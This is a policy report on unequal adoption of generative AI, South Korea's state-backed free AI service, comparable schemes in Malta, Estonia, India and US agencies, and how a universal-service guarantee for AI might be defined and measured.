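Basic chatbots are free, so price probably isn't what keeps most non-users away from AI. Many people in poor countries have no internet connection, and most non-users in the United States say they aren't interested. Price matters more for agents and heavy use, which free accounts mostly exclude.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft, which publishes the broadest international figures, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (software that produces text, images or code on request). The world figure was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's latest release. That is about a billion of the roughly 5.3 billion people in that age group. Singapore reached 64.3%. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked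 21st with 33.0%.

The gap between richer countries (the Global North) and poorer ones (the Global South) depends on how one measures it. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the last from IT之家.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
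| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has barely changed, so use is growing at about the same rate in both groups. The figures also imply that about four fifths of working-age people and about two thirds of AI users live in the South.

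Microsoft infers these numbers from anonymised activity on its own platforms, then adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. It gives a country the regional average when it has too little data for that country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the estimates are weakest for some of the countries most relevant to this question.

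User counts also don't show how much each person uses AI. The September 2025 edition of the Economic Index from Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its population share, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Per working-age person, Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per head had about 0.7% higher use, so a country twice as rich would have roughly 60% higher use. Richer countries also have better internet and more office work, which may explain part of the difference. These figures cover only Claude, which has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

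The best US evidence on age and income is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Share who use AI chatbots |
|---|---|
| All adults | 49% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |

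The age gap is much larger than the income gap. Education matters too, though the evidence is thinner. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) cites a 2025 Brookings analysis which found that 57% of adults, and 67% of those with a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. Since a little over a third of American adults have a bachelor's degree, the rate for everyone else must have been just over half.

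Half of adults is a generous count of AI users because it includes people who open a chatbot once a month. About a third of adults use one at least several times a week. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

Rural Americans, whom the REA and the High Cost programme set out to help, are behind again, this time in using AI. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, about the same as the average for the Global South. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap remains after Microsoft accounts for age, income and population make-up. Lower trust may explain part of it. In Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), more than half of urban respondents thought AI was likely to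 act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural respondents.

### Connection and language

People need electricity, a device and an internet connection to use even a free chatbot. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI. About 66% of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90% in the North.

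By a rough calculation, unequal internet access could explain nearly half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. In the first quarter of 2026, AI users in the South equalled about 23% of the people online there. If the South had the North's level of internet access and that percentage stayed the same, its overall rate of AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. The true effect is probably smaller, because people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already connected.

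Some people without a connection benefit from AI that others use on their behalf, and counts of users don't capture this benefit. In Burkina Faso, according to Anthropic (2026), a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

Some people who are already online lack capable AI because of their language. Models learn mostly from text, and many languages have little digital text. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries where such languages dominate, including Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

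AI performance in the main languages is quickly catching up with English. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. The later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. Microsoft credits better language skills for part of the recent growth in Asia, where the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the models also improved in other ways and Japan introduced new national AI policies around the same time. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers only 14 languages besides English, so it doesn't measure performance in most of the world's languages.

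### Skill and interest

Pew asked the half of American adults who don't use chatbots why not.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% |

Only one in five non-users thought it somewhat likely or better that they would try a chatbot within a year. These answers are the strongest evidence against the idea that the market has excluded most non-users. They don't show whether price keeps people from using chatbots, though, because Pew did not offer cost or a poor connection as a reason.

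People who say they are "not interested" in AI may change their minds with experience, as many American farmers did about electricity, but the Kenyan and Rwandan studies give reason not to count on this. People who don't trust AI with their personal data may already understand it well.

Lack of skill is easier for a government to address. The 29% who gave it as a major reason amount to about 15% of all American adults. Only 6% of adults aged 65 and over feel extremely or very confident with chatbots, compared with about three in ten adults under 30. According to figures Microsoft uses, 48% of people in the Global South have basic digital skills, compared with 70% in the North. Lessons would probably help people who lack these skills more than tokens would.

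### What money buys

Price can explain only a little of the income gap in Pew's table, because basic chatbots are free. Upper-income adults were also more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (59%, against 36% of lower-income adults), and many of them probably have office jobs where AI is useful.

Price matters more for services beyond the free chatbot. Subscribers usually get higher usage limits and earlier access to new functions. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases for the user. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 on its more expensive plans and extended them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

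A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. That is a modest barrier for an American household of three earning $51,900, the top of Pew's lower-income group, because it takes less than half a percent of their income. For a person living on $1,000 a year, like many in the area of the Kenyan electricity experiment, it is a nearly complete barrier because it takes about a quarter of what they live on.

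Companies can buy much more AI than an individual subscriber can, and they increasingly pay by how much work AI agents do. Microsoft's chief executive said in October 2026 that the number of customers paying this way for its Copilot assistant had grown by more than 75% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Use of paid credits for agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers, more than doubled.

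*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In a separate survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26% of American adults who use AI at work said that a task suited to AI took a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

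Better supply does not explain all of that difference, because Anthropic employs people who know AI unusually well, have many tasks that suit it and have reason to be enthusiastic. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) finds a similar divide among the company's own customers. It reports that a typical power user draws on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user, because power users set more complex work. Across more than 70 countries, some countries use three times as much of these capabilities per person as others, and income alone does not account for the gap. OpenAI sells the product it wants people to use more, but its finding still casts doubt on the idea that an allowance would close the gap, since many people don't use all of what they already have.

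### Models that money can't buy

Suppliers also decide who may use their most capable systems. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This restriction affects most people very little, because Fable can do nearly everything they would ask of it, but it matters a great deal to a small hospital or software firm that wants to test its own defences and doesn't qualify.

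Other models are not for sale. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Safety is a serious reason to withhold a model, and it applies to rich customers as much as to poor ones. But when companies withhold their most capable models, a government could promise everyone the best AI on the market and still leave them with less capable AI than those companies have.

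### Is the market closing the gap?

The optimistic case starts with how fast AI has spread without any universal service law. Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although it changed the wording of its question in between. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude use was becoming more even across American states, though not across countries.

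Prices are falling faster still. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a steeper fall than the average.

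If prices fall thirteenfold a year, work that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 60 cents in two. Someone with a thirteenth of a rich user's budget could buy the same performance about a year later. Power lines and telephone exchanges never became cheaper at anything like that rate. If the decline continues, a government that bought everyone today's ordinary AI would soon pay very little, and many people would no longer need the help.

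The weakness in this argument is that by the time last year's best performance is cheap, companies will be paying for something better, and for more of it. Cheaper tokens may even widen the gap in use, since a firm that can run a thousand agents gains more from each price cut than a person who asks five questions a day.

Whether a year's delay in getting better AI does any harm depends on what a person is doing. A pupil who learns algebra from last year's model loses almost nothing. But the delay may harm a tenant whose landlord has better AI, or a small business that has to keep out attackers with better tools. The usage figures can't show how often this happens because they record only who uses AI.

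A government can pay for a connection, a device and some lessons for a person who has no AI at all, and falling prices will help. The gap between ordinary AI and the best AI is much harder to close with subsidies, because it reopens with every new model and because some of the best systems are not sold outside the companies that built them.

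## What are governments already providing?

South Korea is about to make the largest attempt so far to give a whole country free AI. Three groups of companies will open their services on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Malta already offers residents a year of ChatGPT's paid version if they take a course. Elsewhere, governments mostly buy AI for their own employees or for schools, and AI companies give some away to win customers.

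### A basic right that companies deliver

South Korea's science ministry presented its "AI for All" plan to the president on 16 July 2026. According to *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026), the ministry promised a chatbot like ChatGPT by the end of the year, built on Korean models and free to use without limits. People could also use it to find and apply for government services. From 2027, the ministry wants to turn the chatbot into a personal AI agent for every citizen.

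Five days after the briefing, the president's chief policy aide, Kim Yong-beom, wrote on Facebook that people should now regard access to AI as a basic right. He argued that AI will increasingly determine people's opportunities, so the state must make sure nobody is shut out. As Bahk reports, he wants to guarantee every citizen a minimum amount of computing power, which he distinguishes from welfare payments: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce." He also thinks the state should help the market overcome barriers it can't overcome alone and then step back.

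Under the scheme, companies build and run the services, and the state supplies chips and money. In return, the companies must keep essential functions free, even after they have used up the computing power the state supplied. They may charge for premium features and specialised services.

The free service could therefore come to depend on a cross-subsidy from paying customers. Rivals with no free users to support could then undercut the provider's prices, as MCI undercut AT&T's. State funding can prevent this only if it covers most of the cost of the free service.

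Kim called access a right, but the companies' duties come from the terms of a government project. Those terms resemble a universal service obligation, since the service must be free and reach everyone. It is less clear what a resident could do if the free chatbot became too slow to use, or if a later government stopped paying for it.

### Three consortia and two quotas

On 28 August the ministry chose three consortia from six applicants. Their leaders are the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT, and Kakao, which runs a popular messaging app. The details below come from Nam (2026), *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*.

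| Leader | Its own model | Models from other companies | Some of its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Upstage's Solar Open 2, Motif 3, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Tmap Mobility |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Upstage's Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | Daum, Musinsa, Korea Educational Broadcasting System |
| Kakao | Kanana | LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 | Shinhan Bank, Seoul National University Hospital, LG Electronics |

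Kakao will put its chatbot and agents inside its messenger. KT will place access points on the Daum web portal and on partners' shopping and property sites. This should make the service easy to find for people who would never look for an AI app.

At least 50% of the consortia's model use must go to Korean models that their makers trained independently, and at least 30% must go to Korean models from other companies. Accounts differ on whether these shares overlap. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) describes the 30% as additional to the 50%, which would leave at most 20% for other models. Under either reading, a consortium may use a foreign model only where Korean ones can't do a job adequately.

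The 30% rule gives smaller model makers, such as Upstage and Motif, access to customers they would struggle to reach alone. It also keeps each consortium from relying entirely on its own model. But the three services offer users less choice than their number might suggest, because Motif 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 each appear in two of them.

Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, did not take part. It has its own model and already provides free AI services. According to Nam's August article, Naver was reportedly concerned that the tight timetable and the duty to use other companies' models would leave it with little return on its investment. In January, the government had dropped Naver from a separate national model project over doubts that its model's data was independent enough.

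### What the budget covers

For 2026, the government is lending the three consortia a combined 512 Nvidia B200 chips, which are processors used to train and run large models. It had originally planned to lend 256 chips to each of two operators. The operators must forecast their own demand and make a matching investment.

In September the government proposed a larger sum for 2027, 250 billion won for AI for All, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). Gong Jin-ho, the official in charge of AI policy planning at the ministry, said this would rent about 2,000 B200s and support about 10 million users a day, which he called enough. The money makes up more than 80% of the "citizen participation" part of the national budget and is the main reason that part grew 22-fold in a year, according to *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* (손, 2026).

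Parliament passed the 825 trillion won budget for 2027 on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to the Electronic Times article by 박 (2026), *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The science ministry's AI budget stayed at the 9.4 trillion won the government had proposed. The ministry's account of the final budget, published by ZDNet Korea in an article by 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, lists AI for All among its priorities but gives no amount for it. Parliament therefore probably kept the 250 billion won, but it remains a proposed figure.

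It is also unclear how much of the total cost this money will cover. Nam wrote in August that the state will pay part of the cost of nationwide service from 2027, while Han says it plans to cover the operating costs. If the state pays only part, the companies will have to pay the rest, and that amount is hard to predict because users are promised unlimited use.

### How many people can share a chip?

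In July, Nam estimated how many people 256 of the chips could serve. The calculation starts from an Nvidia test in which one B200 produced about 10,000 tokens a second. The chip was running Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

At 50 tokens a second per person, one chip can generate answers for 200 people at once, and 256 chips can do so for about 51,000. Most people use a chatbot only briefly, so the chips can serve many more over a day. Nam assumed that each person asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens each, or about 375 words. Those 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds to generate.

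A day has 86,400 seconds, so 2,160 people could share each of those 51,000 places if they spread their questions evenly over the day. Nam assumed that demand at the busiest time is six times the average, which cuts the number sharing each place to 360 and gives a total of about 18.4 million daily users.

The ministry's figures imply much heavier use per person than Nam assumes. Nam calculates that each chip can serve 72,000 users a day, while the ministry has allowed 2,000 chips for 10 million users, or one for every 5,000. That is about fourteen times as much computing power per person. On Nam's assumptions, 2,000 chips could serve 144 million people a day, nearly three times the population of South Korea.

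The table applies Nam's method to different levels of use. It keeps the speed of 10,000 tokens a second and the sixfold peak, and it spreads the whole 250 billion won over the 2,000 chips.

| Daily use per person | Tokens a day | Daily users on 2,000 chips | Cost per user a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers of 500 tokens | 2,000 | 144 million | about 1,700 won |
| Twenty answers of 500 tokens | 10,000 | 29 million | about 8,700 won |
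| The use that the ministry's figures imply | 28,800 | 10 million | 25,000 won |
| An agent that writes 200,000 tokens | 200,000 | 1.4 million | about 174,000 won |

At 1,450 won to the dollar, the ministry's budget is about $17 a year for each daily user, less than one month of a typical $20 subscription. But the cost rises in proportion to use, so unlimited access becomes much more expensive when people go from asking a few questions a day to handing over long tasks. If all 51 million residents ran the agent in the last row, the bill would be about 8.9 trillion won, nearly the science ministry's entire AI budget.

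The cost of serving each user depends as much on the model's speed as on the number of tokens. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the model in Nvidia's test. Parameter count is only a rough guide to speed, because many large models use just some of their parameters for each token. But a model that ran at a fifth of the speed would serve a fifth as many people per chip, at five times the cost per person. Long conversations also add to the cost, because the model has to process the earlier messages as well as write the next answer.

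The ministry's larger allowance could therefore reflect slower models, heavier use, a safety margin, or some mixture of these. It looks like the more prudent figure for a service that is supposed to include agents. Epoch AI has estimated that costs fall thirteenfold each year. If Korean models improve at the same rate, falling costs would close the gap between the two sums in about a year.

Capacity may be tighter at launch. At the ministry's ratio of 5,000 users per chip, the 512 chips for 2026 would support about 2.6 million people a day. The government estimates that 23 million Koreans, or 44.5% of the population, already use generative AI. If an eighth of them tried the new service on the same day, the companies would need to add chips of their own or answer more slowly.

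### Will people want it, and will it be good enough?

Most Koreans who use AI already rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, all of which have free versions. The Korean services will have to persuade them to switch or attract people who don't use AI at all. Ten million daily users would be about one in five residents. Attracting non-users may be hard, because most Americans who avoid chatbots say they aren't interested, and a free service doesn't change that. The connection to government services could interest such people if it saves them time on forms they have to fill in anyway.

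A free, unlimited service may also attract the customers who cost the most to serve. Nam points out that people who now pay for AI could move their heaviest work to it. Much of the subsidy would then go to people who were already buying AI.

Companies could reduce costs by sending most questions to a small model. SK Telecom has made one with 7 billion parameters, which answers faster and needs fewer chips than a larger model, but a model that small may struggle with complex questions or government paperwork. Users might then have unlimited access to a service they don't much want to use. The ministry has set rules for where the models come from, and "essential functions" must stay free, but a rule about quality would matter more to users.

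An official at a Korean AI company told Nam in July that the timetable was feasible because companies were already developing chatbots, but that it was unclear who would pay for the tokens. The 2027 budget partly settles that question, but it remains unclear to the companies what will happen if use grows faster than the budget.

The plans for agents are less settled than those for the chatbot. On 26 November the head of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, Park Yun-kyu, said this year's service would centre on chatbots, with agents that book rail tickets and tell people about public benefits to follow in 2027. Less than three weeks before the launch, the agency was still discussing privacy, security and limits on agents' misbehaviour with the consortia, as 최 (2026) reported in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*. But the science minister told the cabinet on 1 December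 that the services would include agent functions linked to government systems, according to The Korea Herald. It is reasonable to be concerned that these discussions were happening so late, because an agent that can see someone's benefit records and make bookings can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a poor answer.

Some of the services may also duplicate each other. Parliament's budget office found that an AI assistant run by the interior ministry and a planned platform for public enquiries were similar to AI for All. It also saw an overlap with a new government unit that develops AI services in-house. The opposition tried to cancel that unit's 2027 operating budget of 6.8 billion won (서, 2026, *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*), but the proposed cut did not apply to AI for All.

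The unit's hiring troubles help explain why the ministry turned to companies for the main service. It advertised 26 jobs for AI specialists, chose 11 people, and expected only seven to start. For 23 of the jobs, the normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won a year, while the average AI developer with more than 12 years of experience earned about 107 million won. A government that wanted to run its own national chatbot would have to pay specialists much more.

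### A customer for Korean models

AI for All is also a way to build up Korean AI companies. Pranab Baruah, an AI policy expert whom Han quotes, calls it "essentially an industrial policy" because of the quotas for domestic models. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), by Henry Haggard of the Korea Economic Institute of America, compares it to earlier presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. If the bet succeeds, South Korea would join the United States and China among the few countries with their own capable models.

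The budget supports this reading. The 250 billion won for public access is less than 3% of the science ministry's AI spending for 2027. The government proposed more than fifteen times as much, 3.85 trillion won, for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia chips, mainly to develop Korean models that can compete with the world's best. Park also describes AI for All as a platform on which Korean AI companies can grow.

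The aims of providing access and building a domestic industry can work together. A country that depends on foreign suppliers has little recourse if they raise prices or withdraw a model, so a domestic industry makes the promise of access more secure. Korean companies also gain millions of users they would otherwise have to win from ChatGPT. But the aims conflict whenever a foreign model would serve people better at the same price, because the quotas then leave users with a weaker service for the sake of the industry.

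Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, warns that chatbots developed by the South Korean government could take customers from private firms. He would prefer that public bodies buy commercial Korean services, so that start-ups can show other customers a sales record, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. AI for All partly addresses his objection because companies run it, but a free national service could still hurt companies outside the consortia.

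Haggard argues that a government can provide access by choosing operators and supplying chips, but whether people gain depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions others make about them. South Korea's broad AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes duties for uses such as hiring and health care. He thinks the country still has to build the capacity to check how the new systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

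### What other countries have bought

Other schemes cover fewer people or last for a shorter time. The table sets them beside South Korea's.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who supplies | Who is covered | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, from December 2026 | The state and the operators | Three Korean consortia | All residents | Universal |
| Malta, from May 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI | Citizens and residents who finish a course | Nearly universal, for one year |
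| Estonia, from 2025 | The state and private partners | OpenAI at first | Older pupils and their teachers | School programme |
| Greece, from 2025 | The government and its partners | OpenAI | Selected secondary schools | School pilot |
| Britain, 2025 talks | The government would have paid | OpenAI | Everyone | Idea only |
| India, from 2025 | The companies | Google, OpenAI and Perplexity | Mobile customers and people who sign up | Promotion |
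| US governments, from October 2026 | Each agency, at half price | OpenAI | About 23 million public employees | Bulk discount |

Malta's programme comes closest to South Korea's and is also called "AI for All". Anyone registered with Malta's online identity system can take a free course from the University of Malta and then receive ChatGPT Plus for a year, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). The scheme isn't strictly universal because it excludes people who don't finish the course. But the course addresses a lack of skill, which Korea's free chatbot alone does not. OpenAI presents the deal as part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for national governments, and quotes the hope that other countries will follow Malta.

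Malta's deal lasts a year, which is short for a universal service. Unless the government renews it, residents who have come to depend on the paid version will have to start paying or go back to the free one. Malta also relies on a single foreign supplier, whereas South Korea's scheme uses three consortia and several model makers.

School programmes reach a whole age group without committing the government to serve adults. Estonia began its AI Leap programme in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and also trained their teachers. Greece signed an agreement with OpenAI the same month to try an education version of ChatGPT in a group of secondary schools. Both programmes resemble E-Rate more than Lifeline, because the school receives the service and decides how pupils use it. The E-Rate studies are a reason to measure what pupils learn from these programmes, not only how many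 have accounts.

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed a much larger scheme, which would give everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus at a cost of up to £2 billion. The talks led to no deal that year. £2 billion is about £29 for each of roughly 69 million residents, and a subscription cost about £20 a month at the time. If that was a yearly price, either the discount was very large or most people were expected never to use their accounts.

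In India, companies have given away AI subscriptions without a government scheme. In 2025 the mobile operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a year of Perplexity's paid search service. Its rival Jio offered 18 months of Google's paid AI plan, and OpenAI offered a year of one of its cheaper subscriptions. These promotions cost Indian taxpayers nothing, but the companies had no duty to continue them. They were giving the service away to acquire customers, and could stop when that no longer made business sense.

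The United States has no national scheme for the public, but its governments are large buyers of AI. In 2025 OpenAI offered federal executive agencies its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, as Morris describes in *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Enterprise to the U.S. Government for $1*. Under the terms that took effect in October 2026, described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the licence fee is zero instead of the usual $15 per user a month, and usage is half price until the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments can join, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible. More than a million already had access.

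OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* specifies that each agency places and funds its own order, so an eligible employee won't necessarily get an account. A poor county with no money for AI gets nothing from the half-price offer, while a wealthy state may save millions. Residents benefit only indirectly, if the offer helps their government work better.

The change in terms shows how a promotion can become an ordinary purchase. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees who each use $40 of AI a month at list price. It paid $1 for the year under the 2025 offer and would pay $240,000 a year under the new one. Without any discount, it would pay $480,000 a year for usage and $180,000 in licence fees. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, says agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a long-term purchase and now use it regularly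 enough to pay for what they use. GSA has invited other AI companies to offer similar terms. Agencies will need those alternatives when the discount expires, because many will have built their work around ChatGPT by then.

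## What level of AI service should be guaranteed, and who decides?

South Korea's rules for its national AI service do not specify how good the service must be. A universal service law needs a minimum service level, meaning the quality and quantity of service it guarantees to everyone. Telephone and broadband laws have defined this level by what most customers already buy, by a speed, or by a list of uses, and all three definitions have become outdated.

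### What most people already buy

Congress left the FCC to define the "evolving level" of universal service in the United States. Under Section 254(c)(1) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, the agency considers whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether a substantial majority of residential customers have chosen it, whether carriers are deploying it, and whether it is in the public interest.

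A joint board of federal and state regulators, with one seat for a consumer advocate, recommends a definition of universal service, and the FCC decides. The board made its first recommendation in November 1996, and the FCC (1997) adopted its rules the following May, a day before the legal deadline. But Congress set no timetable for later updates. The board may propose changes "from time to time", and the FCC's one-year deadline to act starts only when it does.

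### Ten megabits

Since March 2020, a home or business in Britain without decent broadband has had a legal right to request a connection of at least 10 megabits per second (Mbps). An earlier government commitment to 2 Mbps had no legal force.

In 2016, ministers asked Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, for options. *Digital Connectivity* (2023), a consultation paper from DSIT, the technology department, describes the three options Ofcom offered. Ministers chose the middle one to balance households' typical needs against the cost.

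| | Basic | Middle (chosen) | Superfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download speed | 10 Mbps | 10 Mbps | 30 Mbps |
| Upload speed | No minimum | 1 Mbps | 6 Mbps |
| Response time | No minimum | Medium | Fast |
| Sharing between customers | No limit | At most 50 to 1 | 10 Mbps reserved for each |
| Monthly data | No minimum | 100 gigabytes | Unlimited |

Under the basic option, a supplier could have complied with a line that became very slow every evening. An AI guarantee that specified only a model would have the same weakness, because the supplier could still make people wait at busy times or cut them off after five questions.

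The 10 Mbps figure quickly became outdated. In 2014, about 15% of British premises couldn't get that speed. By January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026), 89% of homes could buy a gigabit connection, 100 times as fast, but the guarantee was still 10 Mbps.

Parliament had foreseen this in a 2017 law that required a review once 75% of premises had taken up a service of at least 30 Mbps. Ofcom confirmed in December 2024 that they had. Almost a year later, a minister said only that the review would begin "in due course" (Narayan, *Broadband*, written answer to Parliament, 2025). In July 2026, ISPreview found no sign of progress (*Ofcom Confirms Starlink is Viable Alternative to 10Mbps UK Broadband USO*, 2026).

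The British guarantee does include a price limit that rises automatically with inflation. A household has no right to request a connection if it can already buy adequate broadband for less than this limit, which Ofcom set at £45 a month in 2019 and which is now £59.60. Starlink, the satellite internet company, recently began selling a home service for £40 a month, or £50 with equipment rental. Ofcom has confirmed that this counts as an alternative, and some people told ISPreview that BT, the main supplier under the guarantee, had rejected their applications because of it. About 39,000 premises still can't get decent broadband from a fixed line or a ground-based wireless network, but Ofcom now counts only 4,000 as lacking an affordable option.

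The low speed is defensible because ten megabits per second is enough for banking, email and a video call, and a modest guarantee limits what other customers have to pay. But ministers have not had to make that case again, because the review has not begun.

### Eleven uses

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires each member state to define "adequate" broadband, including its speed, in light of national conditions and the minimum speed that most of its consumers have. The connection must also support at least the eleven uses listed in the directive's annex: email, search, basic online learning, news, shopping, job hunting, professional networking, banking, government services, social media and messaging, and calls and video calls of standard quality.

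A guarantee defined by a list of uses should stay current longer than one defined by a speed. If banking websites come to need faster connections, a guarantee of "internet banking" automatically requires a faster connection. But someone has to add new uses to the list, and the 2018 list doesn't include streaming films or using AI.

The list is also too vague to settle much by itself. The European Commission's review of the directive, *On the functioning of the European Electronic Communications Code* (2026), found that national definitions varied but were typically around 10 Mbps, the same as Britain's. Only nine of the 27 member states had designated a company to provide the service.

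The European Commission now wants to drop the list of eleven uses. Its proposed replacement for the directive, the *Digital Networks Act* (2026), keeps the comparison with what most consumers have, but none of its annexes includes the list. According to the text circulated by the Council of the European Union, European regulators would write guidelines and update them regularly. The Commission would review the scope of universal service by June 2034.

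The benchmark is the speed that most consumers have, which is roughly the median, so it rises as people buy faster connections. But a state only has to set its level "in light of" the benchmark, and could still choose a much lower speed.

### The four tests applied to AI

Section 254 probably can't be used to fund household AI, but Congress could copy its four tests into a new law, replacing "carriers" with "AI suppliers." The tests would give different results for a chatbot and an agent.

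| Test | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Plausible for education, weaker for public safety | Plausible for people who can't manage forms and appointments alone |
| Substantial majority | Close | Fails |
| Widely deployed | Passes, since several companies offer free ones | Partly, since the more capable ones mostly require a subscription |
| Public interest | Depends on accuracy and privacy | Harder, because an agent can also spend money and send messages |

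Whether chatbots meet the substantial-majority test in section 254 depends on whether one counts individuals or households. Pew found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, which is not a substantial majority. But section 254 refers to residential customers, who are closer to households than to individuals. If each adult in a two-adult household had a 49% chance of using a chatbot, independently of the other, 74% of such households would have at least one user. The true share is probably lower, because people who live together tend to have similar habits.

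Suppliers could also raise the count, for example by putting their assistants on every new phone and reporting millions of users who had never chosen them. A new law should therefore keep the requirement that people subscribed by choice.

A law based on these tests might therefore cover chatbots but not agents. A better test of need would be whether people who have a service gain something important that others lack, rather than how many people have it.

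### Five ways to define an AI level

| Definition | How to measure it | How a supplier could game it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model | Check which model answers | Keep the name but run a cheaper version | Within months |
| A score on a test | Run the test through an ordinary account | Train the model on the questions | Within a year or two |
| A maximum lag behind the best public model | Compare the service with the best model of, say, a year ago | Delay a release or lobby for a flattering test | Slowly, while the test can still tell models apart |
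| A quota of tokens or computing power | Read the meter | Supply a weak model or pad the answers | Quickly, if people move from questions to long tasks |
| A list of tasks | Have testers try real cases | Do each task just well enough to pass | Slowly, but it misses new uses |

Naming a specific model in the law would be the easiest way to define the guaranteed service, but also the worst. It would make one company's product the legal standard and require that company to keep running it after better models came out.

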